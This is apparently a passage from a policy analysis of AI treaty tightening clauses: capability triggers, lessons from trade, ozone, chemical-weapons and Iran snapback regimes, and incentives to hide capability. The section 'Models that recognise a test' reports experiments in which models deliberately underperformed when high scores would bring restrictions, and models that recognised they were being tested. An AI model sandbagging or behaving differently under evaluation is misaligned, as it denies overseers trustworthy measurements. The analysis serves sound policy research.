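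| Difference between the deals (x − y) | Cost of no agreement to each state | Discount rate (r) | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 1 year |
| 1 | 5 | 2% | 5 years |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10% | Just under 6 months |

These are the model's slowest outcomes, and in others one state may give in immediately. Fearon concedes that theory does not clearly predict the result if states can offer many compromises instead of choosing between two deals. He argues that his model helps explain the early Cold War arms competition. He also draws on talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In its last three rounds, the main obstacle was deciding who would make the necessary concessions, rather than how to monitor or enforce the result. In 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American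 government's authority to negotiate was about to expire.

A tightening clause would probably take longer to negotiate than a mild treaty, because governments would have to agree on several strict steps at once and expect to be bound by them for years. Drafters could lower the stakes by limiting the first schedule to five years, but they would then have to renegotiate in year five. Bargaining early still has an advantage if capability is low, because there is less to gain from cheating and each year of delay therefore does less harm. That advantage disappears if the talks last until capability reaches the trigger level.

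### The Doha safeguard

In July 2008, trade ministers met in Geneva to rescue the WTO's Doha round. They largely accepted that developing countries should have a special safeguard, the right to raise tariffs on farm goods temporarily when imports surged. They could not agree on how large a surge had to be before a country could exceed its existing tariff ceilings. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, proposed a compromise trigger of 140% of average imports over the previous three years. India, backed by many other developing countries, wanted a trigger close to 110%. The United States would not go that low, and the talks broke down on 29 July.

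If imports grow by a steady 10% a year, each year's imports are about 121% of the average for the previous three years. With a 110% trigger, ordinary growth would therefore set off the safeguard every year, which is what exporters feared. Imports would reach a 140% trigger only if they grew steadily by about 19% a year or jumped suddenly, and India worried that poor farmers would be ruined before imports reached that level.

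Negotiators of an AI agreement could have the same argument. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold each year, a trigger set at ten times the compute of today's largest training run would be reached in about 17 months. The leading country could call that growth ordinary progress, while its rival might think 17 months is too long to wait.

The veil of uncertainty did not help negotiators agree on a trigger in the Doha talks, because India expected to use the safeguard and the United States knew that its exporters would bear the cost. But the trigger may not have been the only cause of the breakdown. Ministers had not yet settled the dispute over cotton subsidies, and both countries had elections approaching.

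A draft text in December proposed a smaller tariff increase above 120% and a larger one above 140%. In Fearon's model, narrowing the difference between the deals in this way should shorten the delay, but the members never concluded the round. An AI treaty could similarly attach a mild step to a low trigger and a stricter step to a high one. That might help, but the parties would have to agree on two numbers instead of one.

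### Changing a rule without a new treaty

Once governments have agreed on the terms, they can use several legal devices to stop one party from blocking a change. The table lists them from most to least automatic.

| Device | How the stricter rule takes effect | How a government can still block or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing schedule | A measurement crosses the trigger level | By withholding or disputing the measurement |
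| Reversed default | Someone gives notice, and the parties don't vote to stop it | By denying that the notice was valid |
| Tacit acceptance | The parties adopt a change, and too few object before a deadline | By opting out |
| Majority adjustment | A vote binds everyone | By demanding a veto before joining, or withdrawing |
| Simplified technical change | A council recommends a change, and no member objects | By objecting, which sends the change to all members |

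A self-executing schedule needs no vote. Under the nuclear safeguards formula, for example, a larger stock of plutonium automatically raises the maximum inspection time. A reversed default allows a vote only to stop the change. The WTO adopts dispute panel reports unless every member, including the one that won the dispute, agrees to reject them.

Suppose three governments each have an independent 50% chance of supporting a stricter step. The step has a 12.5% chance of beginning if all three must approve it, 50% if a majority must approve it, and 87.5% if it begins unless all three vote to stop it. Majority rule doesn't help in a treaty between only the United States and China, because a majority of two countries is both of them. They would have to choose between letting either country block a step alone and requiring both to agree to block it.

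Tacit acceptance is common in shipping. Most technical amendments to the main convention on safety at sea take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors account for at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. But a state that objects is not bound by the amendment. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, the country most likely to opt out would be the one whose developer had just crossed the trigger level.

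The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a stronger rule. Its parties can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The change normally binds every party six months later, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have adopted all their adjustments by consensus so far, so nobody knows whether a major power would comply after losing a vote.

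Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept majority rule for AI chips, because the others could write rules aimed at the chips or models that one country mainly used. They think states might accept it if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be outvoted. So majority rule, too, depends on uncertainty about who would lose, and an AI leader has little of that uncertainty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If its Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days later. If a member objects, the change goes to the full conference of members. The first changes to the convention's lists of chemicals added the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. These changes still had to go to the full conference,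 which approved them by consensus in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the poisoning.

That would be slow for AI, because the two waiting periods alone add up to 270 days. If AI time horizons double every 4 months, they would more than quadruple before even an unopposed change could take effect.

### Sanctions on Iran

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal included a procedure called snapback. According to UN News (2025), a participant could start a 30-day period by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return at the end of that period unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but here a veto would block the continued relief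 and so bring the old sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice of snapback on 28 August 2025, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that they had offered to delay snapback if Iran returned to talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The default gave them something to bargain with, but Iran did not accept the terms.

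On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that a second attempt to delay the sanctions also failed and that the UN Secretariat considers them to have returned on 27 September. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), France told the Council that six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 were back in force.

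The reversed default worked as its drafters intended, since neither Russia nor China could veto the sanctions. But both countries say the Europeans had no right to start the process, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). They also argue that the resolution containing snapback expired on 18 October 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

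The dispute has weakened the bodies that should monitor the sanctions. By September 2026, the Council's Iran sanctions committee formally existed again but had no chair, and nobody had reappointed its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Under snapback, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, but the experts' mandate needed an ordinary resolution to continue, which a permanent member could veto.

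The British government says in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the panel will stop operating but the sanctions remain fully in force. The United States plans to set up an independent panel with other countries.

#### What happened to inspections

Inspectors have had very little access in Iran since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That was two months before the Europeans gave notice of snapback, so snapback did not cause the initial loss of access. It may have made it harder for inspectors to return, because Iran responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend an inspection deal with the IAEA. Another war began in February 2026, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

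As of 13 November 2026, the IAEA's only recent visit was to the Bushehr nuclear plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency no longer knows what happened to it.

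The Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

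Other governments can impose sanctions on Iran without its cooperation, but inspectors need that cooperation to enter its sites. A tightening clause depends on inspectors getting access, so reversing the default would help it less than it helps sanctions. The clause could require governments to admit inspectors from a certain date, but it would also need to specify what the other parties may do if a government refuses. For example, they could stop exporting AI chips to that country, because they control those exports.

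### Who makes the determination

Even the most automatic schedule depends on a determination, and a government that can block it has a veto over everything that follows.

The parties could let any one of them decide that the level has been crossed, as snapback did. This is fast, but the others may deny that it had the right to act. In August 2020, the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the US claim that it was still a participant, and the sanctions did not return. A party might also trigger inspections just to look inside a rival's data centres. The rule would be harder to abuse if the party that triggered inspections had to accept the same ones. A worse option would be to let the country whose developer had crossed the level decide, as the original small quantities protocol in effect did.

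A technical body would be less partisan and could repeat its measurements, but governments can weaken it by refusing access, money or appointments. Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body require consensus, and the United States blocked them from 2017. By December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new appeals. The WTO still had to adopt panel reports unless governments agreed by consensus to reject them, but a government that lost could prevent adoption by appealing to a body that could no longer rule. An AI treaty should therefore let evaluators stay in office until the parties replace them, and fund them for several years in advance.

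A vote can settle a case when the evidence is ambiguous. In September 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. No single member could veto the referral, but Russia and China have vetoes in the Security Council. Governments are also likely to vote according to their alliances and interests, and a treaty with only two parties has nobody to break a tie.

With a published formula, the parties agree beforehand how measurements will determine whether a trigger has been met. Governments can still dispute the measurements, as they surely would if a model had cheated on its tests. A formula also cannot account for a danger that its authors overlooked.

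A combination of automatic triggers and a vote would probably work best. A technical body would take the measurements and apply a published formula, and the tighter requirements would take effect unless enough parties voted to reject the finding. Any party could ask for a second measurement, but the requirements would stay in force in the meantime. If the body had made a mistake, the parties would face unnecessary inspections for a while, which seems acceptable for extra visits but less so for access to code.

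### States that make their own chips

Aarne and Petrie raise a more basic objection to fixing thresholds in advance. The parties to a flexHEG agreement would need to set thresholds for which chips must carry the added processor and how many unprotected chips anyone may connect. But nothing would physically prevent a country with its own chip industry from making powerful chips without the processor. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the thresholds would have to be "continuously renegotiated between countries".

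Aarne and Petrie contrast this with rules stored on the chips themselves. In the basic design, every major power must approve each update to those rules, and each update expires after perhaps three months. A chip without a valid update locks, so its owner can't keep using old rules forever. A government that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could exploit this by refusing to approve any update and letting its rivals' chips lock. To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority, or some other share of the powers, extend the existing rules.

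As critics of triggers point out, no clause can compel a state that makes its own chips, but renegotiation can't either. A government can ignore a threshold it accepted last month as freely as one it accepted five years ago. Every agreement of this kind therefore needs the continuing consent of the main powers, but that isn't a reason to think frequent talks are more reliable than an agreed schedule.

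Frequent talks do let governments respond to new evidence. Aarne and Petrie would tighten the limits on unprotected clusters if inspectors were failing to oversee those clusters, or if the models the clusters could train proved more dangerous than expected. They would relax the limits if the reverse happened. The parties could write some of those conditions into a clause and negotiate only when something unforeseen occurred.

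A tightening clause also changes what happens if talks fail. When stricter terms need a new agreement, a government can keep the mild ones by refusing to sign. With the clause, the strict terms apply unless the parties agree otherwise, so a government that wants to avoid them has to break the treaty or withdraw from it. Either step gives the other parties clearer grounds for a penalty, and may be harder to defend to the government's allies or its own public than a long negotiation.

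Pre-agreed triggers would also make refusal easier to see. If inspectors were due at a country's data centres on 1 March and nobody let them in, its rivals would know that day. A government still negotiating over access could delay for a year without revealing whether it ever meant to agree, and could train a forbidden model in the meantime.

With Aarne and Petrie's example values, this difference could determine whether a party defects. If rivals notice a defection at once and respond, the defector might have only a 50% chance of winning the race. Its expected payoff is then 0.68, compared with 1 from cooperating. If it can use talks as cover until its chance of winning reaches 90%, its expected payoff is 1.22, so it has reason to defect.

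The other parties still need a response they are willing to use. A halt to chip exports would do little to a country that makes its own, and the remaining threat may be to abandon the agreement and race to develop more capable AI. Such a race would be dangerous for everyone, so threatening it isn't a credible response to one refused inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught in a violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. If the clause specified those inspections in advance, the parties could resolve a small breach without reopening the whole treaty.

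## Would parties hide or delay evidence of capability to avoid tighter inspection?

Some probably would, because a government that reports a test result showing greater capability would face tighter inspection. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*: people hold back when good performance now would raise what is demanded of them later. It was prominent in early discussions of Soviet planning. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how planners raised a factory's later targets when it met its current one, which gave the manager less reason to work hard.

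### The ratchet effect

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who weighs a higher reward now against a more ambitious target later. The planner raises targets by a rule fixed in advance. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) thought it more realistic that planners set new terms after seeing the results.

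In their model, a factory has either high or low productivity, and only the factory knows which. A productive factory can hide by producing as little as an unproductive one. It reveals its productivity only if hiding would lose it at least as much now as easier terms would gain it later. The planner can make hiding more expensive by paying a higher bonus in the first period, but that doesn't always work. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a similar problem and found that no first-period terms would lead every agent to reveal its true ability.

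A tightening clause resembles Weitzman's case, because the parties write the rule down before anyone crosses a level. In a 1983 version of their paper, Freixas and colleagues argue that a planner is never worse off for committing to a rule, since it can always commit to what it would have done anyway. The commitment doesn't remove the reason to hide, and a government that knows exactly which requirements follow from crossing a level can work out whether hiding is worthwhile. But it doesn't have to fear that an honest report will lead to new demands, as it would under a mild standard with later talks.

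Freixas and colleagues also suggest three reasons why planners rarely commit: others may not believe the promise, a successor may not feel bound by it, and new information may arrive. New information is the main difficulty for AI, because evaluators will need to correct their measurements as models change. If they use one country's honest reports to lower the next trigger level, they bring back the ratchet effect. They could limit this by basing corrections on published research or on results from many developers.

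Competition may also weaken the incentive to hide. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments that found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms faced no competition, and almost none when they did. AI companies have reasons to show what their models can do because they compete for customers and investors, but a secret military project doesn't have those reasons.

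### When honesty pays

Suppose a government's best model has just crossed a trigger level. If the government reports this, it loses 10 units a year to tighter inspection for 5 years, or 50 in total. If it hides the crossing, the other parties find out with probability 0.3 and impose a penalty F, so it loses 0.3F on average. The government therefore does better by reporting only if F is more than 50 / 0.3, or about 167.

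If the crossing also brings tighter inspection to a rival, and seeing more of the rival's work is worth 6 a year to the government, honesty costs it only 4 a year. The penalty then has to be at least 20 / 0.3, or about 67. In general:

F ≥ years × (yearly cost of inspection − yearly value of inspecting the rival) / probability of discovery

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the government cares only about average outcomes, that a cost counts the same whether it comes now or later, and that the other parties always punish what they discover. F includes everything the government loses on discovery. If the government then has to accept the five years of inspection it tried to avoid, that makes up 50 of the 167, so the extra penalty can be about 117. If hiding also costs 4 a year in lost sales because the company can't release the model, the 167 falls to 100.

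The probability of discovery matters most, and the figure of 0.3 over five years is a guess. If other states had a 0.3 chance of discovery each year, the five-year probability would be 0.83, and a penalty of about 60 would be enough. If the five-year probability were only 0.1, the penalty would have to be 500. A probability of 0.1 could be more realistic for a well-hidden project, since Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips. The penalty other states can impose is also limited, and if the most they can impose is 100, they need a 0.5 chance of discovery over the five years.

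The value of inspecting the rival also varies. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Yearly value of inspecting the rival | Cost of honesty over 5 years | Penalty needed for hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 167 |
| 2 | 40 | 133 |
| 6 | 20 | 67 |
| 10 | 0 | None |
| 12 | −10 | None, and exaggeration gains 10 |

If evidence of new capability tightens inspection for every party, a party that reports it also gets to inspect its rivals more closely, which encourages honest reports. This incentive is probably weakest for the leader, which learns less from inspecting its rival. The leader's reports also matter most, because its models normally reach each capability level first.

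A country that is behind may want to exaggerate. Suppose inspection would cost it only 4 a year, because it has few secrets, while access to the leader's data centres is worth 10. If it could start the stricter step by claiming a crossing that never happened, it would gain 30 over five years. This is the easier problem, because evaluators can ask for a demonstration. If they expose nine false claims in ten before the step begins, the expected gain falls to 3, and a penalty of about 3.3 removes it. (If both countries gained from mutual inspection, they could simply start with the strict standard.)

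### Holding back, keeping quiet and rushing

A government or developer can influence when others learn of a crossing in several ways:

- It can postpone the tests that would show the crossing.
- It can keep a capable model internal and release only weaker ones.
- It can stop just below a trigger level until crossing is worthwhile.
- It can rush work through before a stricter step begins.

Some of these actions would be legal under a carelessly written clause, and many have innocent explanations. A company may delay a test because its staff are busy, for example. Rivals would struggle to tell this from a delay meant to avoid inspection, so it could cause just as much suspicion.

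#### Stopping just below a level

Regulated firms often stay below the size that triggers stricter rules. In the United States, banks with more than $10 billion in assets face extra examinations, annual stress tests and a cap on card fees (Liberty Street Economics, *Fear of $10 Billion*, 2016). Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. After a 1995 reform eased the rules for banks with less than $250 million in assets, banks just under that size immediately cut their asset growth by 4.4 percentage points, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022).

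Most banks did not stay below the $10 billion threshold permanently. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, followed 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015. Only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold and then jumped past it, mainly by buying other banks.

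A jump like that would leave AI inspectors less time to prepare. Suppose they start preparing when models reach a time horizon of 2 hours and expect the horizon to double every 4 months, which gives them 12 months before models reach 16 hours. If a developer keeps its released models just under 2 hours and then releases one with an 8-hour horizon, only one doubling remains, so the inspectors have 4 months.

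Sometimes a party only claims to have stopped short of a threshold. French companies take on several legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, noted that many firms have exactly 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used distortions like this to estimate what the rules cost the economy, and in a later version they put the figure at 3.4% of GDP.

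However, the cluster of firms at 49 employees appears in figures that employers declare to the tax authorities. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated the same firms' sizes from social security records, which cover each employee and are harder to manipulate, and the cluster disappeared. Many employers had apparently kept hiring and under-declared their staff, so the rules may cost the economy less than earlier studies suggested.

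False declarations carried practically no penalty, and the correct legal count was so complicated that employees and unions couldn't check it. A firm's declared size determined whether it had a works council, even though the state held more accurate records. A second source of evidence therefore does little unless it counts in deciding whether a requirement applies. Outsiders had the same problem at Zapad 2017, where they could count units but couldn't require Russia to invite observers.

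American export controls on AI chips are the closest example. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exchanged data faster than a set rate. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with rates below the 600-gigabyte-per-second threshold. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, this was legal, but the responsible agency believed such chips could be nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI. A year later the agency replaced the data-rate measure with three others. It only had to rewrite its own rule, whereas treaty parties would have needed a rival's consent.

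A party that can't stay below a threshold may try to have it moved. ICLE, an American think tank, warns that thresholds attract lobbying as well as avoidance. It notes that the $50 billion threshold for banks that might endanger the financial system later became $100 billion and $250 billion.

#### Rushing

The evidence on rushing is more mixed. The US Endangered Species Act restricts what owners may do with land where protected species live. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that fear of these restrictions sped up development by about a year. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied forest owners in North Carolina, who could cut their pines before the trees grew old enough to attract a protected woodpecker. In later work (2004), they found that in the 1980s owners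 had cut younger trees where restrictions were more likely, but they found little sign of this in the 1990s.

Governments may also rush to act before a limit takes effect. The United States carried out a series of high-yield nuclear tests in March 1976, the last month before it and the Soviet Union began to observe their 150-kiloton limit. None of the tests in its next series exceeded 140 kilotons. The United States may have planned the March tests for other reasons, but the approaching limit gave it a good reason not to delay them.

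### Models that recognise a test

So far, people have done the hiding, but models can also score below their true ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models, concluded that its results for Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment because the model so often said it recognised a test.

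That conclusion is about a model's behaviour rather than its capability, and a model that recognises a test may still try its best. The experiments in which models scored lower are more troubling for a tightening clause. Future models will probably learn about any treaty that attaches unwelcome consequences to high scores, because developers train them on public text. But the consequences would be inspections of the developer rather than limits on the model, so the model may have less reason to hold back. The experiments show that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it would be in an official test. It is also unclear how well future models will recognise carefully designed tests.

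Penalties are harder to apply if models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. A government could report a low score in good faith and be wrong, or it could hide that a model had crossed a capability threshold and blame the model for the low score. If the parties punish only deliberate concealment, and can prove it in half the cases they discover, the penalty in the first example has to double to about 333. Punishing every wrong report would also punish honest mistakes. The parties could instead correct a wrong report by starting the stricter inspection step at once, and keep penalties for cases with evidence of intent.

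### What the parties could do about it

#### Smaller steps and more indicators

Tightening inspection in many small steps gives a developer less reason to stop below any one threshold. Suppose a slightly better model is worth 5 a year to its developer. If crossing the next threshold adds 10 a year in inspection costs, the developer holds back, but if the parties split that increase into five steps of 2 each, crossing the next one is worthwhile. Small steps do little to deter a party from hiding all its capability from the start, because it still avoids the full 10.

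With more steps, parties also have more determinations to dispute, and the steps can't be closer together than the measurements can distinguish. Even METR's range for the 80% time horizon was wide enough that evaluators could confuse a 2-hour step with a 4-hour one.

In 2023, the United States began requiring exporters to notify the government before selling chips to China that fell just below the main export limits, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. Chip designers also had to consider that the government might change the limits after seeing how companies worked around them. That uncertainty probably discourages them from designing chips to fall just below a limit. A treaty would struggle to use the same uncertainty, because it would also make governments afraid to report honestly.

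Using several indicators makes it harder to do what Nvidia did and stay below a level by changing only one property. It also requires more access and can produce more false triggers, depending on how the parties combine the readings. The indicators should come from different sources, because a sandbagging model can lower its scores on several ability tests at once but can't change how many chips its developer bought.

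#### Tests and deadlines the developer doesn't control

Developers can't postpone a test if evaluators choose the date. Suppose time horizons double every four months. If a developer tests once a year, its models' horizons can grow eightfold between tests. If evaluators instead arrive unannounced every three months on average, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 in the average wait between a model crossing a threshold and the next test. But the evaluators would need permanent access to models in development, and their visits would interrupt work. They would also sometimes test half-trained models, which score lower than the finished models would, and they could test only models they knew existed.

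The parties could also let each step begin on a fixed date, rather than on a party's notice, unless evidence showed that capability was still below the level set for that step. A government that withheld its results would then face the stricter step anyway. But a low score would delay the step, which rewards sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), so the parties should also ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as chip records. Everyone would also know the date in advance and could rush work before inspection tightened.

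A calendar would also make the clause somewhat less appealing politically, because governments that doubt AI will advance much would be less willing to accept strict steps that begin unless they can prove their case. If AI advances faster than expected, a fixed date comes too late. The date would therefore work better as a backstop, so that the step begins on that date or when the trigger level is reached, whichever comes first.

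#### Using the world's best model

If inspection tightens for everyone when any developer crosses a capability level, a leader that hides its crossing only delays the tighter inspection until another developer crosses openly. With a lead of six and a half months, roughly ChinaTalk's estimate for American developers, hiding saves about 5.4 in inspection costs instead of 50. The penalty needed to deter hiding therefore falls from 167 to about 18.

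This works only if the next developer to cross the threshold reports honestly, because inspection never tightens if that developer hides its results too. A developer with fewer secrets is more likely to report. Even if nobody reports, public releases provide some evidence of frontier capability, although developers may keep their best models internal for months. The burden falls on countries with modest models.

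The parties should not let the compute threshold for stricter inspection rise as frontier systems use more compute. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold common in domestic rules is meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold spares smaller developers, but in a treaty it would delay stricter inspection while dangerous capabilities spread.

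#### Rewards for reporting early, penalties for reporting late

To encourage early reports, the parties could promise that a government reporting at once will face nothing beyond the published schedule, that evaluators will protect its secrets, and that nobody will punish honest errors. They could also waive the first year of extra inspection. That would reduce the burden of honest reporting from 50 to 40 and the necessary penalty from 167 to 133, but inspection would stay weak for a year, just when the parties most wanted it to be strong. Making the promises without the waiver therefore seems better.

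Protecting employees who report a hidden model could help more, because it raises the chance of discovery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, sometimes anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects and, if possible, strong incentives to use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments protect whistleblowers and require domestic developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks.

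Suppose 20 people know about a hidden model and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The probability that at least one reports it is 0.64. Combined with the original 0.3 chance of discovery, this raises the total to about 0.75, so the penalty can fall from 167 to about 67. Assuming independence is optimistic, because staff on a secret state project may all fear the same punishment and stay silent. The parties would also have to investigate malicious or mistaken reports, and some governments would treat the reporting channel as an invitation to spy.

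A penalty for late reporting should grow with the delay. When each year of hiding is worth 10 units to a government and the chance of discovery is 0.3, the penalty needs to be about 33 units for each year. If the penalty were the same for reporting six months late as for never reporting, a government that had missed the deadline would have no reason to come forward. But it is hard to prove when the delay began, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. Evaluators could count from the first test result that showed the model had crossed the capability threshold, but a developer that wanted more time would then avoid running the test.

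#### Dealing with a rush

Apart from small steps, which leave less to gain from rushing, the remedies so far do little to prevent it. The parties could also start the stricter step immediately. In October 2023, the United States announced new chip controls that would take effect on 17 November, then told Nvidia on 23 October that they already applied to some of its chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). That removed most of the month in which Nvidia could have shipped those chips under the old rules.

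Inspectors who need a year to hire staff and install equipment can't start in six days. The parties could require developers to preserve training records from the day of the determination, and let inspectors examine them when the step begins. A developer would then gain less by finishing a project early, because inspectors could still look at it. Developers would object to new duties on work they had started under milder rules. Examining records later also can't prevent the creation of a model that already exists.

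### What would still get through

| Form of timing | Remedies that help most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing tests | Dates the evaluators choose, and steps that begin by calendar | Models that evaluators don't know about |
| Keeping a model internal | Protection for whistleblowers, late-reporting penalties, and levels based on the world's best model | Projects with loyal staff and well-hidden chips |
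| Stopping just below a level | Small steps and several indicators | A sudden jump past several levels |
| Rushing before a step | Records kept from the day of the determination | Work finished before that day |
| Sandbagging, by developer or model | Indicators that don't depend on test scores | Progress from better algorithms, which needs no extra chips |

These remedies would probably work better on companies than on secret state projects. A company that hides its best model loses sales, has employees who can leave for a competitor, and needs investors who want to see results. A state project may have none of these pressures, and its own government would be responsible for reporting it. Rival governments would have to rely mainly on tracking hardware and on their own intelligence services, which may miss a small project.
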